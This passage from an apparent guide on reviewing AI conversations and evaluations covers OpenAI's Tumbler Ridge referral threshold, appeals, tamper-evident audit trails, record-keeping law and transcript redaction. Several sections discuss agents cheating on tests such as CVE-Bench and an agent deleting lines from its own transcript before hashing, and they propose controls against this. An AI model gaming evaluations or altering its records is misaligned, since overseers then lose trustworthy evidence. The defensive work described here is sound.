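Accounts of the review vary in detail. CP24 (2026) quotes OpenAI's general description of its process, in which a small team trained on the usage policies reviews conversations about harming others. The Standard, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do about this account. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, alleging that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's leadership declined. No court has tested these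 allegations, and OpenAI had not yet answered their substance when the province sued (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

The threshold is also unclear because sources word it differently. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) quotes it as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The Standard's version is a "credible or imminent plan". In its letter to the Canadian minister, OpenAI wrote that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". A believable threat with no date could meet the version with "or" but not the versions with "and". A risk is also easier to establish than a plan. Without seeing the written rule, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers applied it correctly.

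OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible and says it would refer the same account today. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, regular checks of its automatic thresholds and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave the account to the police. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) confirms that the company contacted investigators after the attack. Canada's AI minister was not satisfied, and says in BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* that he has not seen a detailed plan for carrying out the promises.

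In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, OpenAI dated its work with experts on the new criteria to "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). If they took effect before February, OpenAI could have applied them to old cases that had fallen just short, and one that a dozen people had debated would have been an obvious candidate. A team that lowers a threshold should reopen closed cases that fell just short of the old one.

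One argument for reporting to the police earlier is that each company sees only part of a person's behaviour. CityNews reports that Roblox had also banned the attacker, and that posts on another site showed an interest in violence. The police were better placed than any one company to combine this evidence. Banning an account also ends the company's view of it without making the person less dangerous, and the person can open another. Waiting to report risks deaths that can't be reversed, whereas an unnecessary police visit can usually be explained and apologised for.

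OpenAI argues for caution on the grounds that an unannounced visit can be distressing and that referrals intrude on users' privacy. Some visits could also end badly, particularly if the person is in a mental health crisis. People who fear a referral may stop discussing violent thoughts, including those who would have accepted help. This objection is stronger if very few flagged users are dangerous, for example if reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts and only ten belong to people who will go on to commit serious violence.

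| Threshold | Dangerous users referred | Other users referred | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 50%, wrongly refers 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Looser: catches 80%, wrongly refers 2% | 8 | 200 | 4% |

The looser rule leads to reports on three more dangerous people and 190 more harmless ones. The rates behind these numbers are invented, since nobody has published real ones. Whether the looser rule is better depends heavily on what the police do with a referral. Harmless users suffer very little from a check against existing records but a great deal from an armed visit.

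OpenAI seems to have moved a long way towards the looser rule. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. The Wall Street Journal reported 15 to 30 referrals in a typical year, so if the two counts are comparable, OpenAI made more than six times as many referrals in that quarter as it used to make in a year. The total doesn't show how many referrals were justified. OpenAI plans regular reports from early 2027, and the most useful number in them would be the share of referrals in which police found a real threat.

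The June 2025 decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. BetaKit reported that OpenAI had not shared the conversations with the public or the Canadian government, so it is unclear whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence or badly wrong. The requirement that a threat be imminent is harder to defend. People who plan violence have no reason to tell a chatbot the date, and a reviewer who finds a threat credible shouldn't have to wait for one. A reasonable compromise would be to drop that requirement, have a specialist check each case quickly, and send the police only the relevant passages.

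### Complaints and reversals

The owner of a banned account at least knows about the ban and can object. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to provide a free electronic complaints system. Users have at least six months to complain after a platform removes their content, makes it less visible or suspends their account. Someone who reported content can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform has to reverse a wrong decision without undue delay and explain its answer to the complaint. Qualified staff have to supervise these decisions, and the platform may not leave them entirely to software.

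Article 20 requires a timely answer but doesn't set a limit in days. It covers platforms that spread users' content to the public, so it doesn't obviously apply to a private conversation with a chatbot. An AI company could still adopt the same rules, with a fixed time limit and a reviewer who took no part in the original decision.

The Act also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, the median time they take to decide them and how many decisions they reverse. These figures don't measure the error rate across all decisions, because users choose which decisions to contest. The high reversal rate in Meta's open cross-check queue likewise applied only to posts that an algorithm had selected. Suppose a platform makes 10,000 decisions, users contest 500 and the platform reverses 200. It has reversed 40% of the contested decisions, but only 2% of all decisions. If a random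 sample then shows that 3% of the 9,500 uncontested decisions were also wrong, that adds 285 mistakes and brings the total error rate to about 4.9%.

People outside an organization can't contest a decision to do nothing if they never hear about it, as was the case for the people of Tumbler Ridge. Reviewers are often the only people who know enough to object, so they need a right to appeal to somebody who doesn't report to the person who overruled them. The record should keep the objection even if the appeal fails.

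### When a developer disputes an evaluator's finding

Developers have good reasons to contest some findings. An evaluator may have used the wrong model version or a broken tool, or mistaken a refusal for a failure. The developer may also be the only party that can explain an odd log entry. But it has a commercial interest in the outcome, and an evaluator that needs its cooperation for the next test may concede too easily.

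A fair procedure could start with the evaluator sending the developer its draft findings, with the passages they rest on, and allowing ten working days for a reply. The developer has to say whether it disputes a fact, the definition or the interpretation, and give evidence. For a disputed fact, someone who didn't make the original finding rechecks the transcript. For a disputed interpretation, a new reviewer reads the item without knowing that anyone has objected. The evaluator then decides, and publishes the developer's reply beside the finding if they still disagree. If the developer doesn't reply in time, the evaluator publishes the finding anyway.

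The developer may need some details removed, such as personal data or an unpatched security flaw. To keep this from becoming a veto, the contract can list the permitted grounds for removal and let the evaluator state that it removed something and why. The developer shouldn't be able to remove the conclusion, and payment shouldn't depend on the developer's approval.

Even a fair appeals process can make a result less accurate. Suppose a model cheats in 50 of 1,000 runs. Reviewers catch 40 of these, miss ten and wrongly flag ten other runs, so they report 50 cases, the correct total. The developer contests the ten false alarms and wins every time, but has no reason to point out the ten missed cases. The published rate falls from 5% to 4%, although every correction was justified. Whenever the evaluator reopens flagged runs, it can counter this by also rereading a random sample of the runs it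 had cleared.

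## The audit trail

If a developer contests a finding months after an evaluation, the evaluator has to establish who made the finding, what evidence they saw and which definition they used. The audit trail holds this information. The software adds an event to the trail each time someone opens, judges, reassigns, reopens or exports an item.

### The fields of a review event

Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether an agent cheated on a cybersecurity test like CVE-Bench. Her finding could produce this event:

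| Field | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and role | Reviewer 2, acting as a reviewer | Nobody can check that the evaluation's author stayed out of the judging |
| Time | 3 March, 10:14:32 UTC | Nobody can tell whether the finding came before or after a report |
| Item and content hash | Item 412, with the hash of its transcript | Someone could change the transcript later without anyone noticing |
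| Model and rubric versions | The exact model version; rubric 1.0 | A change of definition looks like a reviewer's mistake |
| Display | Messages 40–52, without the scanner's result | A reviewer who never saw the evidence looks the same as one who overlooked it |
| Judgement | No cheating | There is no decision to check |
| Reason | The attack follows the intended route | An adjudicator has nothing to assess |
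| Previous value | None | A reversal looks like a first decision |
| Link to the prior event | The hash of the event before it | Someone could remove an event or change the order |

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing even one comma in the transcript changes the hash, so anyone with the file and the recorded hash can check that the file is the one the reviewer judged. Nobody can recover the transcript from the hash, so the team has to keep the transcript too.

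The software should fill in every field except the judgement and the reason. It can record the model version without displaying it, which keeps the reviewer blind.

In its 2024 guidance on electronic records in clinical trials, the US drug regulator (FDA) asks for audit trails to record deliberate actions, such as saving or submitting a record, and any edit to a completed field. They don't need to record every keystroke. If the software prompts someone to correct an answer, the trail should include the original answer, the prompt and the correction. For example, a review tool might prompt a reviewer who flags cheating without citing a message.

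### A finding that changes twice

Suppose item 412 also goes to a second reviewer, who disagrees, and an adjudicator sides with the second reviewer. Two weeks later, the team changes its rubric to let agents download the target's source code, a practice CAISI's staff had thought reasonable on CVE-Bench.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Actor | Rubric | Display | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 10:14 | Reviewer 2 | 1.0 | Messages 40–52 | No cheating: the attack follows the intended route |
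| 2 | 3 March, 15:40 | Reviewer 5 | 1.0 | Full transcript | Cheating: the agent downloaded the source code in message 18 |
| 3 | 5 March, 09:05 | Adjudicator | 1.0 | Full transcript and both findings | Cheating: version 1.0 bans all outside material |
| 4 | 20 March, 11:30 | Queue manager | 2.0 | Subject tags | Reopened: version 2.0 permits source code |
| 5 | 21 March, 14:10 | Adjudicator | 2.0 | Full transcript and earlier entries | No cheating: the agent used no other outside material |

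The software finds the result in force on any date by taking the last settled finding from the events up to that date. A report published on 10 March would have counted item 412 as cheating, but a recount on 25 March would not. If a reader asks why the total fell by one, the team can point to events 4 and 5.

Reviewer 2 missed a case under the rubric she was using, and the team should count it as a miss when it measures her accuracy. A database that kept only the latest value would make her appear to have been right all along, because that value, "no cheating", matches her original answer. The display field shows that her excerpt began 22 messages after the download, which may be why she missed the case.

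Reconstructing the first decision also requires the full text of rubric 1.0 and the original transcript. Teams often edit a rubric in place in a shared document, which leaves the audit trail with a version number that no longer matches any saved text.

Drug manufacturers have a similar rule for test results they decide to disregard. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains that when a company has good scientific grounds for invalidating a result, the full record still includes the result and the investigation that justified rejecting it. Event 3 should likewise stay in the trail.

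### The clinical rules

Clinical researchers and drug manufacturers have long worked under formal rules for electronic records. These rules don't apply to AI evaluations, but they address the same problem of a company holding the evidence about a product it wants to sell.

The US rule is Part 11 of the federal food and drug regulations. Its main requirements are in *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (European Medicines Agency, 2026) sets out the international standard for clinical trials. Its principles and first annex took effect in the EU in July 2025, and a second annex follows in January 2027. Data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA).

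| | Corrections | Time stamps | Review of the trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 11 | A change may not obscure the earlier entry | The computer records the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record | The regulator must be able to inspect and copy the trail, but the section sets no schedule for the company to review it |
| ICH E6(R3) | The record names whoever made the correction and justifies it, with support from records made around the time of the original entry | Times must be unambiguous, for example in UTC | The company plans its reviews and decides their extent according to risk |
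| ALCOA | The original survives, and every change has a name attached | People record the data when they do the work | None of the five qualities covers this, but the FDA expects whoever reviews a manufacturing record to review its audit trail too |

The event described above has more detail than Part 11 requires. The "previous value" and "reason" fields come from the FDA's 2024 guidance, which says a trail must include the old and new values and should include the reason for a change. The guidance also says that the agency uses discretion in enforcing some of Part 11, including the requirement for time-stamped audit trails. Companies may choose safeguards based on a documented risk assessment, as long as they meet the other rules that apply to them.

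According to Bregnhoj's presentation *Data Governance* (2025), the ICH E6(R3) revision changed the definition of an audit trail and added definitions of data integrity and metadata. Besides edits to data, systems must log new accounts, changes to people's roles and permissions, and steps in the workflow. In a review team, this log would show if an administrator had temporarily made himself a reviewer. The guideline forbids anyone to disable the trail. It allows changes to the trail only in rare cases, such as when someone has accidentally entered a participant's personal details, and only if a log records the change and its justification.

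Each part of ALCOA rules out a shortcut that reviewers might take. "Attributable" rules out shared logins. The FDA's manufacturing guidance allows a shared account for people who only view data, but not for people who review a colleague's work. An evaluation team should be stricter, because its trail also has to record who viewed a transcript. "Contemporaneous" means entering data straight away, so the FDA doesn't allow staff to write results on loose paper and discard it after copying them into the official record. A reviewer who keeps notes in a private spreadsheet and enters fifty findings on Friday afternoon creates the same problem, because the time stamps record when she typed the findings rather than when she made them.

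The European Medicines Agency (2023), in a guideline on computer systems in trials, uses a longer list called ALCOA++, which adds complete, consistent, enduring, available when needed and traceable. The agency also says users shouldn't be able to change the clock on the device that supplies the time stamp. Even honest teams in two offices could disagree about which findings came before a deadline, because 5 p.m. on 3 March in San Francisco is 1 a.m. on 4 March in London.

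Somebody also has to read the trail. The FDA compares this to looking at the crossings-out on a paper form. Where manufacturers must review data before releasing a batch of drugs, they must also review the audit trail before release. The European Medicines Agency's guideline on computer systems expects continuing review, focused on the most important data. Reviewers should look for missing data, unauthorised access, signs of manipulation and entries at odd hours. In the ten-person team, the auditor could check the trail before each release decision and ask about unusual patterns, such as forty findings recorded in ten minutes or a series of reversals on the evening before a launch.

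The European guideline also warns that an audit trail can break the blinding, so reviewers in the ten-person team can't open the trail.

### Exposing a changed entry

These rules rely on software that refuses to overwrite earlier entries. The person who runs the database may be able to change it directly. Cryptography can't stop him, but it can make the change visible. The simplest method is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

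*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the *i*th record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two, and H is the hash function. For the first record, a fixed starting value replaces the previous hash.

In a toy version, each record *r*ᵢ is a number, and its hash *h*ᵢ is the last two digits of 7 × *h*ᵢ₋₁ + *r*ᵢ, with *h*₀ = 0. The records stand for the five events of item 412. Someone later changes record 3, the adjudicator's first decision, from 85 to 58.

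| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 47 | 31 | 31 |
| 3 | 85 | 02 | 75 |
| 4 | 30 | 44 | 55 |
| 5 | 61 | 69 | 46 |

If the forger changes only the record, anyone who recalculates entry 3 gets 75, while the stored hash is 02. If he replaces that hash as well, entry 4 no longer matches. He has to replace every hash from entry 3 to the end. (The toy function is easy to cheat, because a forger could adjust record 4 to bring the later hashes back to their old values. With a function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to do this.)

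An administrator with full access can replace every hash in the chain. A short program would recalculate them in seconds, and the new chain, with a final hash of 46, would be consistent. Nobody could detect the forgery from the chain alone. But if an auditor had recorded the original final hash, 69, where the administrator couldn't change it, the mismatch would reveal the forgery.

The outside copy protects only the entries made before it. If the auditor receives the latest hash every evening, the administrator can still rewrite that day's entries until then. He could also delete the most recent entries, since a shortened chain is still consistent. The auditor should therefore record the number of entries with each hash and check that each new chain still contains the old hash at the same position.

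The hash reveals nothing useful about the transcripts, so the team can give it to almost anyone, such as an outside evaluator, a client or a university. The European Medicines Agency's guideline on computer systems applies a stronger version of this idea. A trial's sponsor may never have exclusive control of the data, so either the doctors who run the trial or an independent company keeps an independent copy. According to the guideline, a tamper-proof ledger outside the sponsor's sole control could offer similar security. An independent copy can be used to restore the original entry, whereas a hash only shows that someone changed it.

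### Checking one entry in a large log

Verifying a single entry in a hash chain is slow for an outsider, who needs every record or its hash from that entry to the end of the chain. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculate that a log of 80 million events would require about 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes, while their alternative needs about 3 kilobytes.

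The audit trail uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. With four records, the software hashes each one to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes *a* and *b* together to get *e*, and *c* and *d* together to get *f*. It hashes *e* and *f* together to get the root. Changing any record changes every hash above it, including the root, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains.

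Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants to confirm that record 3 is in the log. The team sends her the record and two hashes, *d* and *e*. She hashes the record to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get *f*, and combines *e* with *f* to get a root. If it matches the one she already holds, the record is in the log and nobody has changed it. The two hashes are called an inclusion proof.

Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. If a log had an entry for each of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search, the proof would need 29 hashes.

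An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to one version of the log, but the operator could still have shown different versions to different people. Crosby and Wallach therefore add a second kind of proof, which shows that an older root and a newer one agree on all the entries they share. Auditors also have to compare the roots they receive, or the operator has to publish each root where everyone can see it, such as in a newspaper.

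Somebody has to ask for these proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries it covers. Random checks help if the tampering is frequent. If an auditor checks one root in ten, and each change can be detected only through the root for its own day, an operator who tampers on 20 days has a 12% chance of escaping detection, compared with 90% for one who tampers only once.

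Certificate Transparency uses the same method on the web. Browsers use certificates issued by certain companies to confirm that a website is genuine, and one false certificate can let an attacker impersonate a bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs built on Merkle trees. The bank can watch the logs for certificates it never requested, and others check that the log operators are honest. This makes false certificates hard to hide, although they can still appear in the logs.

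Most review teams don't need a Merkle tree. If 500 items produce ten events each, the trail has 5,000 entries, and a laptop can check the whole chain almost instantly. A tree is useful when the log is very large, or when an outsider should be able to verify one finding without seeing the others. If outsiders will verify findings this way, each record should include a long random number. Otherwise, someone who receives *d* in a proof could learn what record 4 contains by hashing every likely finding until one matched.

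### What the trail can't establish

A tamper-evident log protects whatever people put into it, including false statements. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious user can enter garbage, and their method only ensures that nobody can secretly alter it afterwards. Drug inspectors have met this problem in practice. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) lists violations that the FDA has cited in warning letters, including batch records signed by people who hadn't done the review, entries for work that never took place, and audit trails that companies had switched off.

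The trail can show that a reviewer didn't read a whole item, for example if she had a 300-message transcript open for only 40 seconds. A long viewing time is much weaker evidence that she did read it, because she could have left the transcript open for 20 minutes while she answered email. Seeded items test more directly whether she reads carefully enough to catch a problem. Her stated reason for a decision may also be incomplete. If a manager tells her over lunch that a launch can't slip, she may clear the item and record only a sensible technical reason.

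Agents raise a problem that clinical trials don't have, since a drug can't edit its own trial records. An agent with a command line can change files on the machine it is using. If the transcript is one of those files, the agent could delete a line before the review software calculates the content hash. The hash would then match the altered version, and every later check would succeed. (A later section covers altered transcripts in the Hugging Face case.)

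The team needs a separate record of the agent's messages, in storage the agent cannot reach. The service that passes messages between the model and its tools can copy each message there as it arrives. The agent's environment should have no password for that storage and no network route to it. The service should also hash each message as it arrives, because if it waits until the end of a long run, someone could have hours to alter the earlier messages.

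The transcript contains the commands an agent sent and the results that came back, but not necessarily everything the commands did. A separate record of network traffic, made outside the agent's machine, can fill some of these gaps. If it shows a connection that is missing from the transcript, a person should investigate, whatever the scanner's result.

### Record-keeping duties in law

Legal duties to keep logs mostly concern what an AI system did. Few of them cover how people judged it.

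Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in the fields the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

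"High-risk" is a legal category based mainly on how people use a system, so a model with dangerous abilities isn't automatically high-risk. The Act also excludes most research and testing before a product reaches the market. Transcripts from a laboratory's pre-release evaluation are therefore not normally Article 12 logs.

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating review records in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The log has to identify them, but Article 12 doesn't require it to include their reasons. The technical documentation for high-risk systems also has to include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Those reports don't have to include a reviewer's original finding or a disagreement between reviewers.

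The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is more relevant to safety evaluations. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign the code agree to document their evaluations and results, and to keep that documentation for at least ten years after a model's release. They also agree to track the key decisions in their risk assessments, and to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. A decision to release a model despite a worrying finding would seem to count as a key decision, but one reviewer's judgement of one transcript probably wouldn't.

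California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. If a developer removes sensitive details from a published document, it must keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require a log of who reviewed what. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as a model was in use and five years afterwards. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, so this duty may no longer apply in its original form.

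| Law or code | System logs | Reviewers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | At least six months for high-risk systems | The names of people who verify biometric matches; signed test reports |
| EU code of practice | No general rule for raw transcripts | Key decisions in the risk assessment |
| California | No general rule | Full versions of documents published with details removed |

A company could meet all these duties and still be unable to explain how item 412 went from "no cheating" to "cheating" and back. It could also keep the reviewers' findings for ten years but delete the transcripts after six months. The content hash would then be of little use, because there would be no file to compare with it. A team that wants others to be able to challenge its findings should keep the underlying transcripts for as long as the findings, within the privacy limits on storing them.

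## Protecting the data under review

Keeping a transcript lets others challenge a team's findings, but someone could also leak it, misuse it or train a model on it. The protection a transcript needs depends on what it contains.

| Content | Who could be harmed | Likely route | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data in user conversations | The user, and anyone the user mentions | A reviewer recognises someone or copies the text, or a court demands it | Remove identifiers, show only what the reviewer needs, delete early |
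| Hazardous technical content, such as a working exploit | The public, or the owner of a vulnerable system | A reviewer or an intruder copies the instructions | Few readers, view-only access, no export |
| Unreleased test questions and answers | Anyone who relies on later results | The text enters a model's training data | Storage that training software can't read |
| A developer's confidential information | The developer | A reviewer or a shared file carries it to a rival | A separate compartment and key for each developer |

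A single "sensitive" label would hide these differences. Removing the names from a conversation about making a poison doesn't make the instructions safer, and the team can't redact the instructions if the reviewer has to judge them. One transcript can also belong in several rows. If an unreleased model solves an unpublished hacking task, the transcript contains an exploit, a test answer and information about the developer's next product. The team should tag each kind of content separately and apply the controls for every tag.

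### Project Lily

In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. They were helping to make the chatbot less flattering and less inclined to talk as if it were human. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* notes that OpenAI's manual safety checks are separate from this work. But safety reviewers read the same kind of material, so their work needs similar protections for users.

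The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the text through Privacy Filter, a model that masks names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers. In its announcement, OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references, and can mask too little when there isn't much context, especially in short texts.

The review screen partly undoes this work. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the screen shows a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which sometimes reveals what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. A few such details can identify someone without a name. Suppose a user lives in a town of 20,000 people, where one resident in 100 is a teacher and one in 1,000 has a child with a certain rare illness. If the two facts are unrelated, the expected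 number who fit both is 0.2, so a teacher whose child has the illness is probably the only one. A neighbour would recognise her from these details, even though a reviewer on another continent wouldn't. A safety team should leave out such summaries by default and supply earlier messages only when they are relevant to the question, for example to show that a user has repeated a threat.

Users may not expect people to read their conversations. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* relays the finding that some had asked ChatGPT to keep their conversation confidential. 404 Media, which published Cox's report, asked OpenAI where it had told users about human readers. OpenAI didn't answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. Tom's Hardware found that the notice was at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice, though not prominently. Constantin points to a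 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that a company must inform people before it passes on their data, even if the recipient can't tell who they are. Companies that remove names therefore still need to tell users.

### Access rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI publishes its reasons for letting people read conversations, and says it logs all access and trains the staff who have it. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* summarises the rules of OpenAI's competitors. The detail about email addresses in the table comes from The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*.

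| | When people may read a conversation | What the company removes first | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters or improve models | Usernames and whatever Privacy Filter detects, in Project Lily | Deletes a chat within 30 days of the user's request, unless it has de-identified the chat or needs it for security or legal reasons |
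| Anthropic | To improve models, if the user's settings allow it, or to investigate possible safety violations | Account identifiers, including email addresses, before review for model improvement | Generally 30 days for Incognito chats |
| Google (Gemini) | To improve its services and protect users | The link to the user's account, before chats go to outside reviewers | Up to three years for chats that people have reviewed, even if the user deletes them; up to 72 hours for chats made with the Keep Activity setting off |

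Anthropic reviews conversations to improve its models only if users have turned on a setting that allows it, whereas OpenAI's equivalent setting is on by default for personal accounts. None of the three companies lets users opt out of safety review. This is reasonable, because someone planning violence could otherwise just change a setting, but it means that safety reviewers read conversations from users who have refused every optional use of their data. Even if OpenAI has agreed to retain none of a business customer's data, its rules for developers let it withdraw that protection for particular models, after written notice, to investigate severe risks. It can then have people read what its classifiers flag.

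Courts can also order a team to hand over text it has kept. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy*, OpenAI objected in 2025 to the newspaper's demand, made as part of a lawsuit, for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the demand as an attack on users, but the risk applies to any organisation that keeps conversations. A team can't be forced to hand over text it has already deleted under its normal schedule.

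### Preparing an item for review

Suppose software flags a conversation in which a user talks about hurting a colleague. Before anyone reads it, the software replaces the account details with a pseudonym, such as "user 7F3". It should choose the pseudonym at random and store the list linking pseudonyms to accounts in a separate system. A hash of the user's email address would be a poor pseudonym because anyone with a list of addresses could hash them all and look for a match. Using one pseudonym for all of a person's conversations helps a reviewer notice repeated threats, but it also lets her build up a picture of that person, so each project should have its own set of pseudonyms. EU law still treats the company's copy of the conversation as personal data because the company can look up the user, for example if it has to call the police.

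Next, a filter redacts the text. It can replace each name with a consistent label, such as "person 1", so that the reviewer can still follow who threatened whom. *Morpheus* (Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Greek hospital notes that uses realistic false names instead. If the software misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell it from the false ones, but nothing marks a mistaken replacement either. The system altered 2.8% of the clinical details it should have kept, and could turn the name of a drug into the name of a person or a street. Visible labels are safer for reviewers who are looking for evidence. If a label covers something important, the reviewer can ask to see the original, and the audit trail records the request and the reason for it.

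The reviewer opens the item in a view-only workspace. The text stays on the organisation's server, and the software disables copying, printing and downloads. A faint watermark with her name would make a photograph of the screen traceable, though it wouldn't stop her from retyping a paragraph.

Export limits have to cover reading as well as downloading. A reviewer who handles 24 items a day has no reason to open 500, so the software could stop her at 50 until a colleague approves more. At 50 a day, copying 10,000 transcripts would take 200 working days, which would give the auditor a good chance of noticing.

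Encryption protects the stored copy. In a common arrangement, each item has its own key, a master key encrypts the item keys, and a separate service releases a key only after checking the reader's permission. Someone who steals a disk or a backup therefore can't read the data. Encryption doesn't protect against an authorised reader or an intruder who has logged in as one.

The team limits the damage from a stolen login by dividing the data into compartments, with a separate store and master key for each developer and each hazardous subject. If 50,000 transcripts are divided equally among ten compartments, an intruder who steals the login of a reviewer with access to one compartment can reach 5,000 of them. The compartments should follow the permission rules described earlier, because separating two developers' files gives little protection if one reviewer can open both.

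People can bypass all these controls by reading copies of the data. A scanner's explanation may quote the conversation, and a search index may contain every word of it, so both need the same protection as the transcript.

### What automatic redaction misses

In Privacy Filter's model card, OpenAI (2026) reports token-level recall of 98% on a large synthetic benchmark. On synthetic medical and legal questions, recall was 79.5% before any extra training. In OpenAI's tests on very short texts, recall was 86.3% when a clue such as "my home number is" came before the identifier and 58.4% without one. For home addresses, it was only 41% even with a clue.

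In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the filter independently and found recall between 49% and 85% on sets of personal data. Uppala counted a detection only if it matched the identifier exactly, so masking a first name but leaving the surname counted as a miss. This probably explains part of the gap from OpenAI's figure of 98%. The filter did best on email addresses and phone numbers, and worst on names and postal addresses.

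Even a low miss rate leaves many people exposed in a large collection. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) compared filters using 100,000 real chatbot conversations, of which about 410 (0.41%) contained a phone number. On two synthetic benchmarks, Privacy Filter detected phone numbers in about 95% and 87% of the texts that had them. If it did as well on the real conversations, it would miss phone numbers in 21 to 55 of them. Some of these would be business numbers, which the filter isn't designed to mask. At the setting Hsu and Berlin used, it would also wrongly report a phone number in up to about 100 conversations.

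Phone numbers are an easy case. Suppose instead that 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations contain personal data, with five identifiers in each. If the filter finds a share *r* of identifiers and its misses are independent, the share of conversations with *k* identifiers in which at least one survives is

1 − *r*ᵏ

| Text on which OpenAI measured recall | Recall | Identifiers missed, out of 50,000 | Conversations with at least one miss |
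|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic benchmark | 98% | 1,000 | About 960 |
| Short text, clue before the identifier | 86.3% | 6,850 | About 5,200 |
| Medical and legal questions | 79.5% | 10,250 | About 6,800 |
| Short text without a clue | 58.4% | 20,800 | About 9,300 |

The table is a rough guide because it treats OpenAI's recall figures as rates for whole identifiers. OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version of the filter in its own work, so Project Lily's miss rate may be lower. In the company's tests, training on a tenth of the available medical and legal examples raised recall on those texts to 96%.

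In *Morpheus*, the software removed 96.6% of identifiers from 500 synthetic hospital notes, which contained almost 16 each on average. The formula predicts that about 42% of notes would still contain at least one identifier, and 42% did. Most of the remaining identifiers were hospital names and addresses. About 10% of notes still contained something linked to the patient, usually a partial date, and only three notes (0.6%) contained a complete item, such as a relative's phone number. A report should therefore state the share of identifiers removed, how many documents still contain one, and what kinds remain.

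Real text can be harder to redact than synthetic text. In *CyberCane* (2026), people checked 28 real emails after redaction and found that 8 of 25 personal identifiers (32%) had survived. The sample was small, with a 95% interval of 12.5% to 56.3%. The researchers also searched all their emails for six types of structured identifier and found none left, so a search for known patterns alone would have made the redaction look much more effective. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), researchers found personal data, including 159 names, in 201 messages that a data provider had already redacted.

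Redacting too much is also a problem. Over 93% of the supposed phone numbers in those tutoring transcripts weren't personal data, because mathematics lessons are full of numbers. Agent transcripts also contain many numbers, as well as file hashes and sample passwords. When OpenAI tested its filter on computer code, about a quarter of the tokens it marked as secrets weren't secrets. In a capture-the-flag transcript, such a filter could mask the flag and leave the reviewer unable to tell whether the agent had found it.

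A second filter may catch few of the first one's mistakes. In *Morpheus*, an independent check on the output flagged only 2 of the 271 remaining identifiers. The check looked for recognisable patterns, such as phone numbers, and most of the missed identifiers had none. Having someone read a random sample of redacted items is more informative. If the reader finds no identifiers in 300 conversations, the rule of three implies that up to 1% of the full set could still contain them, or 1,000 in 100,000.

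### Leaks through contractors

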